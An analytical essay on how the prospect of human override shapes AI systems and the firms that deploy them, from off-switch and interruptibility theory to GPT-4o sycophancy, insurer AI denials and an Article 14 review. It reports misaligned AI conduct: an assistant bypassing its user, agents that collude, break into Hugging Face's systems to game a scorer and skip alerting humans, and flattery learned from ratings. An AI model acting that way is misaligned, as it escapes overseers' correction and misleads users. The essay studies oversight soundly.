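In the original off-switch game, the human knows everything the robot knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) remove that assumption in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* and show that a fully cooperative robot may then bypass a perfectly rational human.

Their example is an assistant that has some code for deleting a user's files. The code suits either the old or the new version of her operating system. The assistant can see which version the code was written for, but not which one she is running. She has the opposite problem. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these payoffs:

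| | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| Old system | +3 | −5 |
| New system | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks first, a user with the old system refuses, because her average payoff from running unknown code would be −1. A user with the new system agrees, because her average payoff would be +2. The average payoff over all four combinations is 1.

The assistant does better if it runs old code without asking and asks only about new code. The user answers as before, but her answers are now always right because the code in question is always new. The average payoff rises to (3 − 1 + 0 + 5) / 4, or 1.75. This is the best the pair can do without talking, and the assistant bypasses her half the time.

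If the assistant could tell her which code it had, she would approve the two combinations that work and refuse the others. The average would be 2, and the assistant could always ask. Garber and colleagues prove more generally that if one side can pass on everything it has observed, the other can safely make all the decisions. The official whose screen shows a ranking without the data behind it is in the same position as the user who cannot see the code.

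Partial remedies are less reliable. Garber and colleagues found cases in which the machine deferred less under the best strategy when the human had more information or the two could exchange a limited message. The expected payoff never fell, so the human was no worse off, but someone who measured oversight by how often the machine asked permission would have thought that oversight had deteriorated.

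These results assume ideal play, shared goals, a single decision and questions that take none of the human's time. The last assumption favors asking. If each question took time worth one point to the human, the robot with the 60% plan should ask only while her error rate was below about 24%, instead of 35%. An office that gives its reviewers four minutes for each case makes the time spent on each question more valuable and also raises the error rate.

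### Systems meant to take no notice

Some designers would prefer a system that does not anticipate intervention. In *Safely Interruptible Agents*, Orseau and Armstrong (2016) consider an agent that learns while a person supervises it and occasionally presses a "big red button" to stop harmful behavior. They worry that the agent will treat the interruptions as part of its environment and learn to prevent them, or even to seek them. They call an agent safely interruptible if interruptions do not distort what it learns in this way.

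Whether an AI system anticipates being overridden depends on its learning algorithm. Suppose a delivery robot can take a corridor or the back stairs. A delivery by the corridor is worth 10, but a supervisor there sends the robot back half the time, and being sent back is worth 0. The stairs are unsupervised but slower, so a delivery that way is worth 7.

One standard algorithm, Sarsa, values a situation by what the agent actually does next, including what the supervisor makes it do:

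value of the corridor = 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5

Since 5 is less than 7, the robot learns to take the stairs. Another standard algorithm, Q-learning, values a situation by the best action available in it, whether or not the agent gets to take that action:

value of the corridor = max(10, 0) = 10

This robot keeps choosing the corridor even though the supervisor keeps sending it back. Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is already safely interruptible and that a small change makes Sarsa so. They prove the same for some idealised agents too powerful for any computer to run, so the property is not confined to simple learners. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, consider not just interruptions but any case in which someone changes an agent's action, and ask which algorithms adapt to the change and which ignore it.

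A veto is influential in politics because proposers adapt to it. There is still reason to design AI systems not to adapt to human intervention, because they may be able to avoid being stopped without changing what they do. No bill in Iceland can bypass the president, so a parliament that fears a refusal has to pass something she will sign or pass nothing. The robot can take the staircase to avoid the supervisor and still make the delivery she was trying to stop. Taxpayers who expect an audit can respond in either way, by reporting more income or by hiding it better.

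Anticipation therefore helps the holder of a power when those she can overrule have no way around her, but may harm her when they do. A designer who is unsure whether every way around an override is blocked has good reason to prefer a robot that never looks for one.

The drawback is that a robot that doesn't learn from interruptions will need to be stopped again tomorrow. To keep it out of the corridor for good, someone has to change what it gets rewarded for. That is tolerable when the button is for rare emergencies, as Orseau and Armstrong had in mind, but it would work poorly for an official who corrects the same mistake in forty letters a day.

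In the off-switch game, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues want the robot to treat the human's use of the switch as evidence about what the human wants. Orseau and Armstrong, who proposed safe interruptibility, want it to learn as if nobody had pressed the switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call the two approaches complementary, which is fair because theirs concerns what an agent decides and safe interruptibility concerns what it learns. A developer still has to choose, for each kind of intervention, whether the system should learn from it.

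### Learning what people approve of

Chatbot developers generally want their systems to learn from people's reactions. In a common method, people compare pairs of answers, a second program learns to predict which answer they will prefer, and training pushes the chatbot towards answers that the second program scores highly. The anticipation therefore happens during training, before any particular user has asked anything, and it concerns the reactions of the people who compared the answers. A parliament would be doing something similar if it drafted bills to resemble those that past presidents had signed, without checking who the current president was.

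The method teaches a system what people approve of, which is not always good for them. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company began to withdraw the update three days after releasing it. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter account from the same week, attributes the problem to too much attention to short-term feedback and too little to how people's use of the chatbot changes over time.

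Flattery can also lower an override rate. If someone asks an AI system whether to leave her job and it calls the idea brilliant, she has less reason to reject the advice than if it had listed objections. The advice is worse because the system fitted it to the reaction it anticipated.

Political scientists studied a similar problem in elected leaders long before today's chatbots. In 2001, Brandice Canes-Wrone, Michael Herron and Kenneth Shotts published a model of a leader who wants to win re-election and has private information that a popular policy is a mistake. The leader may pander by choosing the popular policy anyway, an incentive that a Stanford GSB article (2011) sums up as "When in doubt, do the popular thing." Whether the leader panders depends largely on whether voters will find out how the policy turned out before they vote.

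A simplified version with invented numbers shows how this works. A leader is 80% sure that the unpopular policy is right. If voters do not learn the result before the election, she wins with probability 0.7 after choosing the popular policy and 0.4 after choosing the unpopular one. If they do learn it, she wins with probability 0.9 if her choice was right and 0.1 if it was wrong. With r as the chance that they learn the result, her chances of winning are

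popular policy: 0.7 × (1 − r) + 0.26 × r

unpopular policy: 0.4 × (1 − r) + 0.74 × r

She does better by pandering if r is below about 38%. Above that, the same wish for approval leads her to choose the policy she thinks is right. In the full model, a leader's competence and her challenger's quality also matter, and some leaders have a reason to pick a policy that is both unpopular and wrong.

People who rate a chatbot's answer within seconds of reading it are like voters with r close to zero. They know whether they liked the advice about the job, but not whether it was good. Judging by the model, asking them again in six months would weaken the incentive to flatter, but the ratings would arrive slowly and many users would never reply. Garber and colleagues cite a related finding by Lang and others that, when raters see only part of what a system did, training on their ratings can favour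 work that looks good but hides flaws.

Unlike the leader, who chooses the popular policy to win despite knowing it is probably wrong, a chatbot can learn to flatter people without any such calculation, because training strengthened whatever they had liked. Appealing to its better judgement would be pointless, but changing the ratings used in training might work.

### Whose reaction the agents expected

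Language-model agents often write out their reasoning as they work, which gives researchers some evidence of whose reactions the agents expect. The largest published record of this kind comes from an incident in July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. About 1,200 agents that should have been working in isolation had found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, based its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) on those messages and some 1,300 transcripts.

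METR judged that the agents attacked mainly to find out how the test's automated scorer worked, and less to steal the answers. Of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour, 97 showed an interest in the scorer. About 60 were mainly interested in it, and about 30 were mainly interested in solutions or other agents' records. These figures are rough, because METR had an AI model classify the transcripts and did not have time to check the results carefully.

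The agents were anticipating a reaction. Early on, they had worked out how to produce correct answers without doing the tasks as intended. They could have submitted those answers, but they expected the scorer to read their transcripts and disqualify them. They got this idea from reading the published paper about the test. OpenAI had not set up any such check, but expecting one still changed what the agents did.

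The change was hardly an improvement. A minister who expects a refusal can soften her bill, but many of these agents could not do their tasks in the permitted way. The test's creators estimated that this was true of 30–40% of the tasks. The agents could have accepted failure or reported that the task was impossible, but many looked for ways to make an unacceptable answer look acceptable.

Agents also often reasoned about automated security checks that might block their next step, but very rarely about whether a person would notice. METR's search found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human to what was going on, and none of them alerted anyone.

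The agents paid more attention to one another. They developed their own system of holds and vetoes, which sometimes worked. One agent asked the others for consent before emailing a researcher to request access to a dataset. Another vetoed the email as social engineering (manipulating someone into granting access), and the first agent dropped the idea. In other cases, the agents had little real chance to veto. One announced a risky step, allowed about 40 seconds for objections, and went ahead when none arrived.

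It is unclear why the agents reasoned so little about people. They may have expected nobody to react in time. Or automated scorers may have supplied most of the rewards in their training, giving them little chance to learn from human reactions. METR's search may also have missed some cases, particularly because GPT-5.6 Sol, which ran the search, was one of the two models involved in the attack. About 95% of the agents were copies of the other, a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, so products that people use every day may behave differently.

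Agents often wrote that the attack was outside the scope of their task, so ignorance of what people wanted does not explain their behaviour. One agreed that the attack was out of scope but reasoned that it should continue because its task was impossible and its peers were taking part. This is a problem for the remedy that the off-switch game suggests, which is to make a system less certain of human wishes. That uncertainty gives a system a reason to defer only if it is trying to fulfil those wishes. These agents pursued a passing score even though they had a fairly accurate idea of what people wanted.

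By 13 July, Hugging Face had intervened and locked the agents out of its systems. Some of the remaining agents noted that their stolen credentials no longer worked. Another, according to METR's partly uncertain paraphrase, attributed its errors to an overloaded service and decided to wait for it to recover. The robot in the off-switch game has a reason to respect the switch because it can tell a human decision from an accident such as a lightning strike, but this agent apparently mistook a human decision for a technical fault.

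## Whether the organisations that deploy AI anticipate being overridden

People's power to override an AI system may shape its output even if nothing in the software represents those people, because whoever builds, tunes or buys the system expects them to react.

Iceland's parliament could not remove the president's veto with an ordinary bill, so a majority that feared a refusal had to change the law it wanted or drop it. A deployer has another option because it usually decides how people may override its system. It can respond to expected overrides by changing what the system recommends or by making overrides harder. Both lower the override rate, but only changing the recommendations gives the people who can override the system any influence.

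### Larger boxes at Alibaba

At the warehouses of the Chinese online retailer Alibaba, an algorithm tells workers which box to use for an order and how to pack it. Workers departed from these instructions for 5.8% of packages, typically by using a larger box. In *Predicting Human Discretion to Adjust Algorithmic Prescription*, Van Mieghem, Sun and colleagues (2022) tested a new algorithm that predicts which packages workers are likely to move to a larger box and changes the instructions for those packages in advance. According to Miller (2020), in *New algorithm predicts and adjusts to human decision-making*, the new algorithm recommends a larger box from the start.

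The experiment ran from 27 August to 9 September 2018 and covered 757 workers and 782,360 packages. The researchers randomly assigned orders to the old algorithm or the new one. Among the packages that the new algorithm targeted, the share that workers moved to a larger box fell from 29.5% to 23.8%, and average packing time fell by 4.5%.

The workers need not have become more obedient, because the new instructions were closer to what many of them would have done anyway. Their habit of switching boxes now affected even the packages they packed as instructed, which is the kind of influence Friedrich had in mind. If Alibaba could have stopped workers from switching, it would have had less reason to recommend larger boxes.

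The company probably also made some unnecessary concessions. Under the old algorithm, workers left about 70 of every 100 targeted packages in the recommended box or a smaller one. If the new algorithm assigned a larger box to all 100, most of those boxes went to orders that did not need one. Some of the time saved may have come from larger boxes being easier to pack rather than from fewer overrides. *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice* (Grand-Clément and Pauphilet, 2022) describes the targeted orders as those more than 50% likely to be overruled. That is hard to reconcile with a switching rate of 29.5%, unless the predictions were too high or the 50% refers to something else.

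Alibaba was adjusting to the workers' behaviour without deferring to their judgement. Van Mieghem and colleagues distinguish deviations based on information the algorithm lacks from deviations that occur because the instructions are too complicated or the worker does not want to follow them. For example, the algorithm did not account for items that fold or compress, so workers could fit some orders into smaller boxes than it recommended. The new algorithm was designed around switches to larger boxes, so it did not use this knowledge.

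Larger boxes cost more, but Miller reports that the savings from fewer packing delays outweigh the cost and could exceed $2.6 million a year. This estimate comes from an article by the business school where one of the researchers worked. The experiment lasted two weeks, which is too short to show whether workers who got larger boxes would eventually start switching to even larger ones.

### Advice for people who follow only some of it

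Alibaba adjusted its instructions after another program had worked out the best way to pack each order. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet propose building people's expected behaviour into the calculation of the advice itself. They assume that people follow a recommendation with probability θ and otherwise do what they usually do:

actual behaviour = θ × recommended behaviour + (1 − θ) × usual behaviour

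The best advice can then differ from the best decision. Suppose a hospital's system can recommend a standard drug, worth 4 points to the patient, or a stronger one. The stronger drug is worth 10 if a doctor adjusts the dose the next day and −10 if nobody does. Doctors usually prescribe the standard drug and leave doses alone. If they always follow the system, it should recommend the stronger drug and then the adjustment. But if they follow each recommendation only 60% of the time, this advice is worth

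0.6 × (0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10) + 0.4 × 4 = 2.8

The patient would do better if the system recommended the standard drug, which is worth 4 whether or not doctors follow the advice. In this example, recommending the stronger drug is better only if doctors follow more than 70% of the system's advice.

Once the system recommends the standard drug, the override rate falls to zero, because doctors would have prescribed that drug anyway. Their readiness to ignore advice has changed every recommendation, but the override rate doesn't measure that influence. This resembles a legislature passing the bill the president will sign, except that the designer and the doctors both want the patient to recover.

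Rare overrides can also matter if they come at the wrong moment. If an unadjusted dose of the stronger drug were worth −1,000, the drug would be a bad recommendation even if doctors followed 99% of the advice, because its expected value would be slightly below zero. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet prove more generally that even rare departures from the advice can make the results arbitrarily bad.

They support their method with mathematics and simulations but did not test it on people at work. Its basic version also treats θ as fixed, although doctors might follow more of the advice if the system explained why the dose needed adjusting. If the system recommends the second-best treatment because it expects doctors to mishandle the best one, they get no chance to learn, and a careful doctor who would have adjusted the dose never hears about the stronger drug.

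A designer can avoid this by changing when a system gives advice but not the advice itself. In *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers* (Noti and Chen, 2022), people first made their own estimate of how likely a criminal defendant was to break the terms of pretrial release. A program trained on earlier participants' estimates then decided whether showing them an algorithm's estimate would help. Noti and Chen kept this program separate from the one that estimated the risk, to avoid skewing the risk estimates towards whatever influenced people most.

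The experiment had 1,096 online participants. Those who always saw the algorithm's estimate accepted it 30.5% of the time. When a program chose whether to show the estimate, it did so in 37% of cases, and people accepted it 73.5% of the time. A third group, which saw the estimate in randomly chosen cases, accepted it 68.3% of the time. Most of the increase therefore seems to have come from showing the estimate less often, and only a little from choosing the right cases.

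Groups that accepted more of the advice did not always make better decisions. On Noti and Chen's quadratic score, which penalises large errors most heavily, the group that received advice at random times scored 0.755, below the 0.770 of the group that always saw it. The group that received advice at well-chosen moments did best, at 0.781. The participants were not judges and nobody's freedom depended on their answers, so the exact rates may not carry over to a court. But a deployer that wants fewer rejections could evidently get them by giving advice less often, even if decisions became slightly worse.

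### Counting on patients not to appeal

According to a lawsuit, the American insurer UnitedHealth had little to fear from overrides of its AI because it expected hardly anyone to seek one. The case concerns Medicare Advantage, in which private companies provide government-funded health insurance, mostly to older people. The plaintiffs are patients, or the estates of patients, whose insurer stopped paying for the care they needed after leaving hospital. They blame a program called nH Predict, made by naviHealth, a UnitedHealth subsidiary.

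The *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024) alleges that nH Predict compares a patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical function with a database of six million patients to predict how long the patient will need care and when they should leave. The complaint also alleges that UnitedHealth knew 90% of its denials were wrong, and kept using the program because only about 0.2% of patients would appeal and the rest would pay for their own care or go without.

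They also describe a second restraint on overrides, inside the company. Drawing on reporting by the medical news site STAT, they allege that managers set a target of keeping nursing home stays within 1% of the predicted number of days, and disciplined or dismissed employees who deviated. For a predicted stay of 20 days, 1% is less than five hours. If the target applied to an average across patients, one extra day for one patient would use up the allowance for five such patients.

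UnitedHealth denies all of these allegations in its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), filed on 4 September. It admits that patients can appeal its denials of coverage to independent review organisations, which can overturn them. According to the Star Tribune's *Lawsuit alleging UnitedHealthcare used faulty AI to deny coverage advances*, the company says that medical directors, not AI, decide on coverage.

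No court has found that UnitedHealth did what the plaintiffs allege. In February 2025 the judge dismissed most of the claims and let two continue, both about whether the company broke its contracts with patients. The case is not yet a class action. Elkins (2026), in *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*, gave the plaintiffs until 31 December 2026 to request class certification and required the case to be ready for trial by around 6 December 2027. Hoff (2026), in *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit*, reports that patients in a similar case against another insurer, Cigna, have asked a California court to approve a class of 3 million.

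The two best-known numbers in the complaint are weak. The plaintiffs took the 0.2% appeal rate from a study by KFF, a health policy research organisation, but that study covers insurance sold to individuals under the Affordable Care Act, not Medicare Advantage. KFF also has figures for Medicare Advantage, which HEALTH CARE un-covered's *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands* appears to use. In 2023, insurers made nearly 50 million decisions on whether to approve care in advance and denied 3.2 million requests. Patients or their doctors appealed about 12% of the denials, which is 60 times the rate in the complaint, and won more than 80% of those appeals. (HEALTH CARE un-covered is a newsletter critical of insurers, and its figures cover all Medicare Advantage plans and all kinds of care.)

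The 90% error rate is the share of challenged denials that the plaintiffs believe were reversed. It is a poor guide to the error rate among unchallenged denials, because people with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal. If, as the industry figures suggest, patients appeal 12% of denials and win 80% of those appeals, reviewers reverse 9.6% of all denials. The overall error rate could then be anywhere from about 10%, if every unchallenged denial was correct, to about 98%, if every one was wrong. Even a reversal doesn't prove that the original decision was careless, since an appeal may include medical records that the insurer had not seen.

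The override rate, as defined for automated decisions, is therefore about 10% of denials. Overrides make up about 0.6% of all 50 million decisions, which happens to match the rate at which Polish clerks refused profiles.

Correcting the appeal rate from 0.2% to 12% hurts the plaintiffs' credibility more than it hurts their argument about incentives. Suppose an insurer saves S dollars by denying a request, patients appeal a share a of denials and win a share v of appeals, and each appeal costs the insurer an extra k dollars. The expected saving from a denial is

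S × (1 − a × v) − a × k

With S at $10,000 and k at $500, an insurer expects to keep $9,981 at the complaint's rates and $8,980 at the industry's. At the industry's rates, each appeal would have to cost the insurer more than $75,000 on top of the care to remove the incentive. At either set of rates, the prospect of appeals would barely change the behaviour of an insurer that thinks only about the money from each claim. This calculation shows only an incentive, and most companies have incentives they don't act on. It also leaves out lost customers and lawsuits.

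Gene Lokken, the lead plaintiff, was 91 when he broke his leg and ankle in 2022. Unlike the patients who did not appeal, he had appeals submitted on his behalf. UnitedHealth's answer to the lawsuit confirms this, and also that the insurer did not cover the care he received after the denial. His family paid for nearly a year, until he died.

The insurer could also benefit in court when patients don't appeal. In a *Joint Status Report* (2025), UnitedHealth reserved the right to argue that the plaintiffs had failed to complete the mandatory appeal process before suing. If courts accept such arguments, a patient who gives up after the first refusal may lose both the care and the right to sue.

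Evidence about what the company expected may still appear. *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case* (Becker's) reports that in March 2026 a judge granted, at least in part, the plaintiffs' requests for six of seven categories of documents. According to HEALTH CARE un-covered, these cover how UnitedHealth built nH Predict, whether it meant the program to replace doctors, and what savings it expected when it bought naviHealth. Evidence that the company used a forecast of patient appeals to set its denial policy would support the central allegation. If managers softened the program's predictions because reviewers kept reversing them, the documents would instead show that appeals did influence the company, contrary to the plaintiffs' claim.

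### Taking away the occasion

The American immigration agency ICE has used a computerised risk assessment to advise officers whether to detain or release people they arrest. The agency reportedly altered the tool so that it no longer recommended release. An officer who wanted to release someone then had to go against the tool's advice.

An override rate would be misleading in such a case. Suppose the original tool recommends release for 30 of 100 people and detention for the other 70. Officers follow every recommendation to detain, but also detain 20 of the 30 people whom the tool would release, so they override it 20 times. After the alteration, the tool recommends detention for all 100, and the officers release the same 10 people as before. They now override it only 10 times, although every person receives the same decision.

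These invented figures fit two explanations for such a change. The agency might be adapting the tool to officers who kept rejecting its recommendations, much as Alibaba adapted its instructions to workers who wanted larger boxes. Or it might want more detention and be using the tool to pressure officers who still released people. Releases should change little under the first explanation but fall under the second, because an officer now has to justify each one. Even if releases did fall, the cause could be a new policy or a different group of detainees, so an observer would need to compare similar people before and after the change.

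A deployer can also keep its recommendations unchanged and block the overrides it expects to be bad. Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues studied a company that sets prices by algorithm but lets employees propose changes. In a field experiment with 32,000 products in 12 countries, the company blocked some of the changes that a separate prediction ranked as likely to do worst. The company anticipated overrides precisely and used that knowledge to reduce employees' influence. This may be good for the business, since people often override algorithms unwisely, as the merchants in Kesavan and Kushwaha's experiment did.

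Developers of AI agents can respond to overrides by changing what the agent proposes or how often it asks. Anthropic's figures for Claude Code offer clear evidence only of a change in how often it asks. The company used the 97% approval rate for commands to justify replacing most requests with an automated check, so people had fewer chances to refuse because they had rarely refused before. This is sensible if the rate was high because the questions were tedious and the answers obvious, but less so if people had stopped reading the requests, since the rate would then be little evidence of whether the commands were safe.

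Refusal rates after such a change are hard to interpret. Suppose an agent asks a user to approve 100 commands, and she would refuse 3. If an automated check approves 90 of the harmless ones, she sees the other 10 and refuses 3, so the refusal rate rises from 3% to 30%. If the check also wrongly approves 2 of the commands she would have refused, and sends her 2 more harmless ones instead, she refuses 1 in 10. Two commands she would have stopped now run without her knowledge, but the refusal rate has still more than tripled, which looks like better targeting.

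Plans are a better place to look for a change in what an agent proposes, because Claude Code's users rejected 39% of them. A developer has good reason to reduce that number, since each rejection wastes computing time and annoys a customer who could switch to a competitor's agent. To find out whether rejections lead to better plans, researchers would need to compare rejection rates for successive versions of an agent on similar tasks and have the plans judged independently, because a lower rate could also mean that the plans had become more persuasive or the users less careful. Similarly, experienced users interrupt Claude Code more often, but this does not show how the developer responds to the interruptions.

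### What Article 14 requires

European law will soon require many deployers to make overrides possible. Article 14 of the EU AI Act covers "high-risk" systems, which include many used in employment, public benefits and migration. Developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, and remain aware that they may rely on it too much. They must also be able to disregard or reverse its output, and to stop the system. Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

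These duties were due to apply from August 2026. The National Law Review reported in July 2026, in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, that a new law had postponed the high-risk duties. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that count as high-risk because of how people use them, such as those that assess benefit claims, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products that already have their own safety rules.

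Article 14 strengthens the position of the person who can override the system, but it doesn't give the deployer much reason to fear an override. A Polish job centre that forbade clerks to refuse profiles would have trouble showing that they had the authority Article 26 requires. But if the clerks were free to refuse and did so every day, the ministry would face no consequences under Article 14, which does not require a deployer to count overrides, publish the number or change a system that people keep correcting. Other parts of the Act require monitoring and a response to serious risks, so persistent corrections could matter indirectly, as evidence of a fault.

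A deployer might reasonably fear the regulator. The Act allows fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, for breaches of these duties, although each member state decides how far to fine its own public authorities. The cheapest response may be to improve the evidence of oversight, with training certificates and a clearly visible button, without changing the AI's recommendations. A deployer might even welcome a few overrides as evidence to show an inspector.

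### When changing the system is worth it

A deployer's decision to change its system depends first on how much overrides cost it. Suppose redesigning a packing algorithm costs $500,000 and each override wastes $2 of a worker's time. If workers override 5.8% of packages and the redesign would prevent all of those overrides, it pays for itself after about 4.3 million packages. A large retailer packs that many quickly, but a small one may never do so. At the Polish rate of 0.6%, it would take almost 42 million packages. Rare overrides therefore justify a redesign only if each one is expensive or the deployer is very large.

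The deployer also has to see the overrides and treat them as information about the system. Poland's profiling tool recorded every refusal, but clerks feared that supervisors would use the record to question their decisions. In Allegheny County, staff often corrected for a faulty risk score without realising that the software was broken, so their good decisions did not lead anyone to repair it. A record of overrides can improve a system only if someone responsible for the system reads it and staff are not afraid of having their overrides recorded.

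Liability can make an organisation pay for AI decisions that nobody overrode. In the insurance example, an individual appeal costs the insurer at most the care it should have paid for plus some paperwork. A class action could add the claims of people who did not appeal, which is why the decision on class certification matters so much in the UnitedHealth case. If insurers expected to pay those claims too, a low appeal rate would protect them much less.

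A deployer learns how people respond by dealing with them repeatedly. Most patients are rarely denied care, and are ill when it happens, so an insurer learns little about how any one of them will respond. A nursing home deals with the same insurers all year. If the home helped every patient to appeal, and the share of denials appealed there rose from 12% to 60%, an insurer that lost 80% of appeals would keep about half of what it saved by denying care, down from 90%. The insurer would then have reason to look more closely at requests from that home, though it might also try to send its patients elsewhere.

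That last possibility exists because a deployer will weaken an override if doing so is easier than changing the system. This is easiest when the people who hold the override are its own employees, whom it can discipline, hurry or stop asking. Alibaba's packers were employees too, but they had the boxes within reach and could take a larger one whatever the screen showed. An insurer has no authority over the independent organisation that hears an appeal, so it cannot set that organisation a target of staying within 1% of the prediction.
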